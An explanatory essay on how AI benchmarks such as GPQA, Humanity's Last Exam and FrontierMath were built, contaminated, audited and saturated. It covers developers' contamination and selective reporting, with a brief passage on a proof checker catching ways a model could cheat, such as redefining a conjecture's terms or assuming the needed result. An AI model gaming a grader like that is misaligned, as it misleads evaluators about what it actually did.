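Several people in the Hacker News discussion saw nothing wrong with it. One wrote that getting better at drawing SVGs is a useful skill and sarcastically accused the companies of "skillmaxxing". Designers and programmers want icons, diagrams and animations for web pages, and a model that has practised on thousands of different drawings is better at making them, even if the practice was meant to improve its result on a test.

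Others objected that the test had been interesting only because companies weren't training their models for it. In 2024, a model needed general programming skill and a general sense of how objects fit together to draw a passable pelican. Training a model heavily on drawing improves its pelicans but may not improve those general skills. According to one commenter, Recraft V4, a specialised program for producing SVGs, draws much better pelicans than general models do, but nobody would take that as a sign of broad intelligence.

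Gemini 3.1 Pro's announcement reported a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, more than double the previous model's. This makes it a poor example of a model that made a huge leap in animated SVGs but was otherwise unimpressive, which is how one critic described it. Alibaba's laptop model is a better example. It beat Claude Opus 4.7 on both the pelican and the flamingo, but Willison did not believe it was the better model overall. The flamingo result is evidence against narrow training on the famous prompt, so the model's skill at drawing seems to have been real, but that skill was no longer a good indication of its other abilities.

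Whether such practice counts as gaming depends on what the pelican is supposed to measure. If it measures skill at drawing in code, improving through practice is fair. But many readers came to use it as a rough guide to general ability, and for that purpose it becomes misleading once some companies practise more than others, the distortion that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described. Google advertised its drawings as examples of Gemini's drawing ability. It would have been rigging the test if it had trained for them and then presented the pelican as proof that Gemini reasons better than its rivals.

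It is also unclear how broad the training has been. A Hacker News user who makes crime maps asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a simple cartoon knife to use as an icon, and found all the results quite bad. If a model can draw a pelican in a scarf on a seaside promenade but not a knife, its training may not have covered drawing in general. One person's icons are weak evidence, but they suggest a better test than trying other animals and vehicles. A tester could start with the pelican, move gradually to less similar subjects such as a knife, a floor plan and a wiring diagram, and see where the quality drops.

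## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, written by paid experts

Knuth's and Willison's questions drew attention because people already knew who they were. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam were designed to be standard tests, and they gained prestige because their organisers paid specialists to write questions that hardly anyone else could answer. Both became standard benchmarks. They are much longer than the lists discussed so far, so memorising a few answers would hardly change a score, but the way the organisers selected questions caused other problems. In July 2026, one of the two was also involved in a well-documented case of test questions appearing in training data.

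### Checking a question nobody can look up

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. David Rein and colleagues, most of them at New York University, released it on 20 November 2023, the date given in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Levesque and colleagues had also called their pronoun puzzles Google-proof, but GPQA's creators tested their own claim by paying people to search for the answers.

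A specialist wrote each question. Another specialist in the same field answered it and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it once before a third specialist tried it. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with unrestricted access to the web and the chance to earn large bonuses for correct answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these non-experts spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The specialists got 65%.

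A specialist's answer can be marked wrong because the question is faulty or because the specialist made a mistake. GPQA's creators read all the specialists' comments and found that in about a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist had admitted a mistake. Specialists disagreed with the official answers 35% of the time, so these admitted mistakes make up about 9% of all answers. Counting them as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74%, which means up to 26% of the questions could be faulty.

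The harder subset, called Diamond, was meant to remove most of these. It contains 198 questions that most non-experts got wrong. For each question, either both specialists answered correctly, or one did and the other made a clear mistake. Most published GPQA scores are for Diamond.

The creators roughly estimated that each question took two hours of work, with 30 minutes for writing, 15 minutes for each of two specialists and 20 minutes for each of three non-experts. At almost $100 an hour, that comes to about $200 a question, and the whole project cost about $120,000.

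The creators published the questions with their answers but took some precautions against leaks. They put the files in a password-protected archive, which keeps out automatic crawlers even though anyone can find the password. They also added a canary string and asked users not to post examples online. These measures reduce accidental crawling but do little to stop someone from downloading the file and rewording the questions.

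### A prize for defeating the models

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran it with Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors whose questions were accepted could also become co-authors of the paper, which has one of the longest author lists in the field.

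Each question for Humanity's Last Exam had to be too hard for leading models before any person reviewed it. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then commented on the questions, and the organisers and a further group of experts chose the final set. Reviewers did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than about five minutes.

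The organisers also kept a private set of questions to check whether models had learned the public ones specifically. But the companies whose models filtered the questions received every one as a prompt, including those later kept private. They did not receive the answers, so this is less serious than a leak of the whole test. Outsiders also have to trust Scale AI to keep the private questions separate from its business of selling training data.

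cesaregardito's *Humanity's last exam*, a blog post by a mathematician with two questions in the set, describes what the filter was like to use. He typed in a question and, separately, its answer. Three basic models tried the question, and if all of them failed, two advanced models tried it. He found the page so convenient for experimenting that he never stopped to record his failures.

He began with group theory that a good undergraduate could do, and the models solved it. They also solved problems from his master's notes, which OpenAI's o1 usually got at the first attempt. He had more success with modular representation theory, the subject of his doctorate. He didn't think these questions were harder than the ones from his master's degree, only less common. He had expected Galois theory to be difficult for the models, but none of his questions on it got through. He suspected that the models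 had seen a lot of it.

Some of the models' correct answers were guesses backed by bad reasoning. He tried to exploit this by writing questions whose obvious guess was wrong. This worked once, and that question is one of his two in the exam. In three other cases, a model found a better answer than the one he had in mind. His account suggests that the filter favoured questions that were misleading or on obscure subjects, as well as difficult ones, so a low score is limited evidence of a model's mathematical ability.

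### From first scores to saturation

GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out. Developers soon began to include the test in their announcements, and *BetterBench* (2024) notes that by 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute had put it in Inspect, its software for testing models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, found that leading developers' own Diamond scores mostly matched its results. This is evidence against invented scores and generous marking, but not against contamination, because a model that has memorised the questions will do equally well whoever runs the test.

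By 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 95.45%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*. The top three models were within 0.75 percentage points of each other, or about one and a half questions out of 198. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has stopped running Diamond on new models because the benchmark is saturated.

Scores this high may exceed the share of valid questions. LabIndex, a site that tracks benchmarks, cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of Diamond may be invalid, or roughly 16 questions. If so, a model that scored 95.45%, missing nine questions, gave the official answer to at least seven of the invalid ones. It could have done so without cheating. For example, one physics question in GPQA refers to the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, although only processes that act on states have them, and one of its formulas is also wrong.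 A physicist could still find the intended option by checking which ones satisfied some basic conditions. But a model that had memorised the official answers would also get such questions right, so the last few points on Diamond are hard to interpret.

When Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025, GPT-4o scored about 3% on it, and no model in the first round reached 10%. The organisers' selection rule made these scores unusually low. They accepted a question only if a set of models that included GPT-4o failed to answer it correctly, so GPT-4o would have scored close to zero if it had answered the same way every time. Davis had objected to a similar selection effect in Alexander's retest of GPT-3. A new model no better than GPT-4o would probably have scored higher because nobody had selected the questions against it.

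The exam still became a standard, and companies now cite it as evidence that their models reason well. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 40.4% on the text-only questions and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 39.0%. In early 2025, cesaregardito was willing to bet that models would overtake the test before Christmas. They did not, partly because many of the official answers were wrong.

### Why a hard test collects wrong answers

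If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. A rule that accepts only questions that models fail will therefore accept nearly every question with a wrong official answer and reject most of the sound ones.

This effect could be large. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports research that found up to one in twenty benchmark questions invalid. If the same share of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, 3,500 would be faulty. If the models "failed" nearly all of these, the faulty questions would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that got through, and reviewers would have to find them, often with five minutes or less per question. The problem gets worse as models improve, because better models filter out more of the sound questions by answering them correctly, but hardly any of the faulty ones.

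The first prominent audit of Humanity's Last Exam came from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science. It combined human reviewers with an AI system that searched published papers, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported. About 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that were misleading or that the literature contradicted. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

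The organisers had also offered rewards for reports of errors. In later versions of their paper, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a closer review of biology, chemistry and health. Part of the gap between these estimates and FutureHouse's figure may come from what each group counted as an error, since most specialists may still accept an answer that one paper contradicts.

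Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the faults they corrected were only in the worked solutions, which are not used in scoring, so the 46% of questions corrected is not the share that was marked wrongly.

One of the corrected questions is about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A small draft model proposes each word, and the main model accepts it with a probability equal to the main model's probability for that word divided by the draft model's, up to a maximum of 1. The question asked what fraction of words the main model would accept if the same model did both jobs. The two probabilities are then equal, so the ratio is 1 and the model accepts every word. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics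 chips round numbers slightly differently in the two jobs. A model that applied the formula correctly would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question get into the exam.

Comparing scores before and after correction gives an estimate of how many faults affected marking. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the questions where the auditors had changed the wording or the answer, and 9.95 points on the text-only exam as a whole. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the exam (9.95/38.04). The figures for four other models give the same share.

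| Questions | Who checked | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, all questions collected | GPQA's creators | Specialists disagreed and admitted no mistake | Up to 26% |
| GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | Possibly invalid | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Phan and colleagues | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| Its biology, chemistry and health questions | Phan and colleagues | Experts disagreed with the answer | About 18% |
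| Its biology and chemistry questions | FutureHouse | Answer wrong or misleading | About 29% |
| Its text-only questions | Zhai and colleagues | Wording or answer changed (estimated from scores) | About 26% |

The corrected questions were also easier than the others. GPT-5.2 got 52% of them right, compared with about 40% of the rest. This fits the idea that many of the corrected questions had looked difficult only because the official answer was wrong.

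One reason for caution about this audit is that Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and used several models' answers to help find suspicious questions. If their experts tended to side with the models in unclear cases, every model's score would rise, whether or not the new answers were better. But experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's own model gained no more than competing models.

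Wrong answers in the answer key lower all the scores without necessarily changing the models' order. The seven models in the comparison ranked the same before and after correction, except that the correction broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports a similar result for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where corrections raised scores but left the rankings much the same.

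The faulty questions also help detect memorisation. A model that had learned the published answers would score well on these questions when marked by the original answers and badly when marked by the corrected ones. All seven models did the opposite, scoring between 8% and 20% with the original versions and between 43% and 52% with the corrected ones. Some of the gain came from clearer wording, but the pattern makes it unlikely that any of these models had simply memorised the exam.

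### Models that can search

A model with web search may find a copy of the test with the official answers. It may also find the answer to a question in an ordinary article or textbook, and so answer correctly without the expertise the question was meant to require.

Humanity's Last Exam was screened for questions that a model answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it. People then checked these by hand and removed the ones that were easy to look up.

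Copies of the test are harder to remove, because researchers need them. Many are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. In tests on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, models with search found the official answers there for about 3% of the questions. When the testers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Because this affected so few questions, the overall score would have changed by less than half a point, which is enough to reorder nearly tied models but too little to explain a large lead. Blocking Hugging Face also leaves copies on other sites, and more appear as more people discuss the test.

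### The reworded GPQA questions of July 2026

In July 2026 a group of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S, a language model for German and English funded by the German economics ministry. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that it beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano by 9.6 points, or about 19 questions, on GPQA Diamond. The two models have the same internal design, which the developers presented as an advantage because any difference between them should come from the training data.

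The AI researcher Elie Bakouch reported that some of that data consisted of light rephrasings of GPQA Diamond questions, and that the developers had trained the model on them for ten epochs, or complete passes. Bakouch estimated that this produced about 70% of the model's reported lead over a similar model.

The developers confirmed the leak within two weeks of the release. The revised version of their technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), traces it to QA-base, a dataset they had built from reworded practice questions for 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Many benchmarks have a "train" part for practice and a "test" part for scoring. GPQA has only test questions, but Hugging Face labels its single file "train" by default. The developers' software selected files by label, so it included all of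 GPQA.

They then checked the rest of QA-base and found the same mistake with three other tests, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling. They removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models and published a corrected dataset. They also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out tests because it had included GPQA. Their software now uses a list of approved files for each benchmark, and they search the final training data for word sequences that also appear in their tests.

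Droste and colleagues say they had no warning of contamination during training. Over the later stage of training, the model's Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 points. A sudden jump was unlikely because they had mixed the data evenly through that stage, which spread out the reworded questions. They acknowledge that watching scores does not protect against contamination.

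Project members also pointed out, correctly, that the affected data was a tiny fraction of the total. This is not very reassuring, because GPQA Diamond is tiny too. If each question takes about 300 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), ten passes over its 198 questions in two languages come to about 1.2 million tokens. The later stage used more than 6 trillion, so the developers could have trained the model on every question twenty times using less than a five-millionth of that stage's data.

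Bakouch's 70% is harder to assess. The most direct check would be to repeat the later stage of training without the GPQA questions and compare the two models. The revised averages are consistent with a large effect in English, where Soofi S now leads Nemotron by only 0.6 points. In German it still leads by 4.6 points, as one would expect from a model trained on much more German.

The Decoder reports that a separate evaluation on withheld test data confirmed the results. The evaluation is useful evidence but not independent, because the company that ran it, Ellamind, is a member of the consortium whose staff helped to build the model.

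Carelessness explains the GPQA leak better than intent does. The developers did not report scores on the other three tests, so they had nothing to gain by training on them, while a mistake with file labels would affect all four. Outsiders found the questions because the developers had published the training data, and someone rigging a benchmark would be unlikely to publish the evidence. The model also still got more than half of Diamond wrong after ten passes through the reworded questions, and a developer determined to cheat could have done much better.

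It was serious carelessness, though. GPQA is one of the best-known tests in the field, and its creators had asked people not to spread the questions. The developers reworded them, published them and reported the model's score as a result on a held-out test. A search for exact matches might have missed the rewordings, but someone reading the list of benchmarks in QA-base could have noticed that GPQA has no practice questions.

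The developers included the rest of QA-base deliberately. They added practice for 25 benchmarks to the stage of training that uses the best data, then reported scores on some of the same kinds of test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described this as training on the test task. It is common, and Droste and colleagues say the makers of Nemotron and Olmo 3, another open model, used comparable data. It may have affected more of the results than the GPQA leak did. Soofi S narrowly beats Nemotron on two well-known English programming tests, but scores 31.0% to Nemotron's 38.1% on LBPP, a programming test designed to avoid contamination. A difference on one test could have other causes, but this one is consistent with some of the model's skill at programming tests coming from practising for them.

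## FrontierMath, OpenAI's access to it, and the Erdős problems

Anyone could download GPQA, so its questions could end up in Soofi S's training data by mistake. To avoid this, Epoch AI kept nearly all of FrontierMath secret, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems it had commissioned from professional mathematicians. But OpenAI had paid for the problems and could read most of the solutions, and the public learned this only after OpenAI had announced a record score on them.

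### Hard problems that a program can mark

Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024. As Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson explained in *FrontierMath* (2024), more than 60 mathematicians contributed, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each answer is something definite that a program can check, such as a very large whole number or a polynomial. Reviewers tried to keep a model's chance of guessing right below 1%, compared with 25% on GPQA. Six leading models, all able to write and run code, solved no more than 2% of the problems.

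Epoch published comments on the problems from two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Timothy Gowers said they looked like "things I had no idea how to solve". Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging" and thought that, without a real expert in the area, solving them would take something like a graduate student working with an AI and algebra software.

Gowers and Tao had looked at some of the research-level problems, but FrontierMath also included easier ones. According to *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post, about a quarter of the problems were at the level of olympiads, the competitions for gifted school pupils. Half were of medium difficulty, and the hardest quarter would take an expert weeks. The mathematicians' comments therefore described only the hardest part of the benchmark, while a percentage score covered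 all of it.

To keep the problems secret, Epoch had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems or write them up in online editors. It published only five samples at first. Ars Technica reported that the questions were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them, and a commenter on Hacker News assumed that nobody but Epoch would ever run the test.

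### How OpenAI's role became public

Epoch approached several possible funders before reaching a deal with OpenAI. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December.

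At that announcement, Mark Chen of OpenAI said o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, while every model then available scored below 2%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The sentence didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors still didn't know who had paid for their work. The contractor believed that even some of the paper's named authors had not known. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that keeping quiet had been a mistake, and that Epoch should have refused any deal that prevented it from being open with the mathematicians.

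Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had access to every problem statement and every solution except 50 that Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, though only verbally.

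Epoch's first explanations were confusing on two points. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the source of the money, while the later statement said Epoch had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if Epoch could mention a company but not name it, and it had told some contributors that much. Besiroglu also referred to the held-out set as if it existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it, a discrepancy that bruce pointed out at the time in *Bruce’s Shortform*. So when OpenAI announced 25%, Epoch had no held-out set to check the score against. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

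Some critics thought Epoch had wronged the contributors, a few of whom would have refused to help OpenAI build better models. One mathematician, who had guessed that a company was paying, drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and later thought staying had been the right decision. Other critics doubted the score, or objected that OpenAI could use the problems for its research while its rivals could not. OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out", and Besiroglu said this matched Epoch's understanding.

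### What the access allowed

OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, so it could have trained a model on them. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, and several critics thought it unlikely because a hard test that no model has seen is more useful to a developer than one inflated score. One contributor was not reassured by the promise not to train on the problems, because outsiders could not check it and developers often train on test data without noticing.

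The promise also did not rule out other uses. Developers try many methods and keep those that work, which is faster when they can run a good test at any time. OpenAI could have run FrontierMath on small or half-trained models, compared prompts, or used the written solutions to check a program that grades each step of a model's reasoning. If Epoch alone had held the problems, OpenAI would have received only one score for each finished model, which would have helped much less in choosing methods.

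Choosing methods this way can produce real improvement, but it can also inflate the score. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 180 problems, and each version has a true success rate of 25%. Chance alone can move their scores by about three percentage points in either direction, so the best of the ten might score 30%. Publishing that score would overstate the model's ability by five points, even though no version had trained on any of the problems.

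The particular advantage of this arrangement was that OpenAI could practise on the test whose results it was going to announce. One commenter on LessWrong asked why OpenAI's access mattered, since the company could have paid mathematicians to write private problems. Another roughly estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. OpenAI could easily have spent that on a private set, but the public would not have cared about its score on one.

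OpenAI ran o3 on the problems itself, chose the settings and announced the result before Epoch could check it. It also controlled when Epoch could reveal the funding. The contractor had heard that OpenAI used the problems for validation (checking models during development), but this remains hearsay.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch reported that o3 had solved about 10% of the FrontierMath problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* noted that the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Chen had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used a lot of computation on each problem.

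The gap has several possible innocent explanations. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for cost and speed, unlike the December version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, and that it tested o3 on 180 problems while Epoch used 290. The difference in problems can't explain the whole gap if the 290 included the original 180. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, so even if the December model had failed the other 110, it would have scored about 16% on the larger set.

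Computing power made a large difference on another test too. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the December version of o3 scored 76% on its visual puzzles with limited computing and 88% with the limits lifted. The effect of computing power makes it less likely that o3 had memorised FrontierMath's answers. Recalling a stored answer takes little computing, so a model that had memorised them should have scored well even with limited computing.

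The headline figure still misled anyone who expected the same performance from the product. Meta faced a similar complaint in 2025, when it denied reports that it had published Llama 4 scores from an internal version. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) recalls that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. OpenAI had at least said in December that its score depended on unusual settings.

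### The problems OpenAI could not see

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, the models should do better on the problems whose solutions it had than on the held-out ones. Epoch has published this comparison for two later models. It covers the original collection, now called Tiers 1–3, and Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that Epoch added in 2025. Two of the Tier 4 problems are public, and OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the other 48.

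| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solution | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The GPT-5 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-5.4 Pro figures from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro gaps statistically significant. On Tiers 1–3, the ten-point gap has a 95% margin of about 15 points either way. The Tier 4 gap is larger, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what cheating would predict. With so few problems, chance alone would produce a gap that extreme about 7% of the time. The held-out Tier 4 problems may also happen to be easier.

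These results are good evidence against large-scale memorisation of the solutions, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. The margin on Tiers 1–3 allows for an advantage of up to about 25 points on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. In those tiers, OpenAI also had the statements of the held-out problems, so it could have had its own mathematicians solve them, though there is no sign that it did. The comparison also doesn't show whether OpenAI used FrontierMath to choose its training methods, because a method that makes a model better at mathematics in general would improve its results on both groups of problems.

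Testing a model sends even the fully held-out problems to whoever runs it. To keep the problems secure when it tested one model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, Epoch used the servers of another company, Fireworks. Epoch has also become more open about payments. When xAI paid it to test Grok 4, it disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement.

### Tier 4 from 38% to saturation

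GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on all of Tier 4. It solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint and had thought the problem was harder than it was. Epoch lets models search for mathematics papers, so using the preprint was within the rules.

Secrecy had also made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the problems. In 2024, a second review of a sample found errors in about one in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch released a revised version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, including the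 two public ones.

An error in the statement of one public sample problem provides a small check on memorisation. Several models gave 281718171540, the correct answer to the problem as printed, rather than the official answer. If they had simply memorised that answer, they would have repeated it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, or 40 of its 41 private problems. This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's access does not explain its models' results. Even if all seven problems Epoch removed were held-out ones, 13 held-out problems remained, and the model must have solved at least 12 of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8%, although Anthropic had no access to the solutions.

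OpenAI changed the rival scores in its announcement. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure for Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. On 41 problems, those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Astra's own score did not change. OpenAI said the corrections gave its best estimate of each model's performance, and that scores on most tests vary by a few points from run to run. That may be true, but the lower figure made Astra's lead look twice as large as in the first version. Any company can revise rival scores like this, whether or not it has seen the test questions.

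On 12 September, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Epoch had released Tier 4 only 14 months earlier.

### Problems without an answer key

By then Epoch had a new benchmark with no secret solutions. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems and offered cash prizes for some of them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, and by the end of 2025 many people were trying them on AI models. The problems had become an informal test, like Willison's pelican, but they varied enormously in difficulty. Bloom had criticised their use as a benchmark because many of the ones AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods.

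Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more careful version. The website listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, and Epoch asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult. His selection became 68 conjectures, precise statements that nobody had proved or disproved. Each had to be significant enough that settling it would earn a human mathematician a paper in a leading journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

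Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* how a model can pass. Epoch states each conjecture in the language of Lean, the proof checker that Kim Morrison used on the solution to Knuth's problem. The model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, within limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A program called Comparator then confirms that the model has proved exactly the statement Epoch set, and rechecks every step. It also catches some ways of cheating, such as redefining a term in the conjecture to make it trivially true, or adding the needed result as an assumption.

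This design removes several problems that affected FrontierMath. There is no answer key, so nobody can leak it, no sponsor can have privileged access to it, and no error in it can lower a model's score. Epoch can publish the entire test. A company would have to find a proof before it could train a model on one, and that would itself be a mathematical achievement.

The company could still mislead people about who or what found a proof. If its mathematicians, or a much more expensive AI system, secretly solved a conjecture and the company trained a cheaper model on the proof, that model would appear to solve an open problem for under $300. Nothing suggests that this happened with the first results. In repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures with three different arguments each, which would be unexpected if it were reproducing a single stored proof.

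A solution may also already be in the literature, unnoticed. Bloom lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and the 2011 preprint shows that even the person who posed a problem can miss relevant work. More often, the literature contains most of the necessary ideas but not the final step. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that combining known ideas can be legitimate research, and that even experts may take time to decide how much of a proof is new.

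The formal version of a problem can also differ from what the mathematician meant. Google DeepMind's library already had Lean statements for 50 of the 68 conjectures. Epoch had an AI system write the other 18. Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch said that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain. In an earlier project, one Erdős problem used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. An AI system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version stayed open.

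Requiring proofs in Lean can also make models look weaker than they are, because a model could find a proof but the money could run out before it finished translating it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model's 18-page argument disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that a human reader would accept by reference.

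Epoch's earlier set, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, used a different grading method, in which a model has to find an object, such as a graph, that a program can check. Most open problems don't have that form. A model also can't succeed if the object doesn't exist, and Epoch estimated that this could be the case for 10% to 40% of the problems in the set. In the Erdős benchmark, a model can also succeed by proving a conjecture false.

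### The first results

In August 2026, Epoch tested five models on the 68 conjectures, giving each model one attempt per conjecture. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%). OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 settled none.

Problem 126, one of Astra's successes, concerns a set of n different whole numbers and the primes that divide the sum of at least one pair. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number of primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, and Erdős asked whether it always grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n. Ignoring constant factors, this raises the guaranteed minimum for a million numbers from about 14 primes to about 1,000. The attempt in the official run cost $247.

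Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt had cost $405, which was over the limit. They had metered Astra's spending at an older model's rates because OpenAI had not announced Astra's prices, which turned out to be about twice as high.

Two against zero is weak evidence about how the models compare. A rival with a 50% chance of solving each of the two problems Astra solved would have missed both one time in four. Astra's own result is more reliable. Epoch later reran Astra on the same problems, and counting the official run, it solved problem 126 in all four attempts and problem 74 in all six. With larger budgets it solved five conjectures at least once, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

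### Tao's complaint and OpenAI's October proofs

A company that reported only those five successes could have made Astra look far more dependable than it was. Tao described this problem in August in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He wrote that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled conditions, and that companies announced their successes but not their failures. He added that they often left out the number of attempts, the cost, the human help and the overlap with earlier work. Adamczewski and Bloom grouped his complaints into the first four faults below and added the fifth.

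| Fault in announced successes | Why it matters | How FrontierMath Erdős deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures go unreported | Nobody can calculate a success rate | Epoch fixes the problems in advance and reports every result |
| Attempts and costs are unknown | An expensive, lucky success can look routine | Each model gets one attempt and $300 |
| Human help is unclear | A mathematician's hints may have done the hard part | The model works alone in a published harness |
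| The solution may overlap with earlier work | The model may have copied or lightly adapted it | No solution was known in August 2026 |
| Different models try different problems | Nobody can tell which model is better | Every model gets the same problems and conditions |

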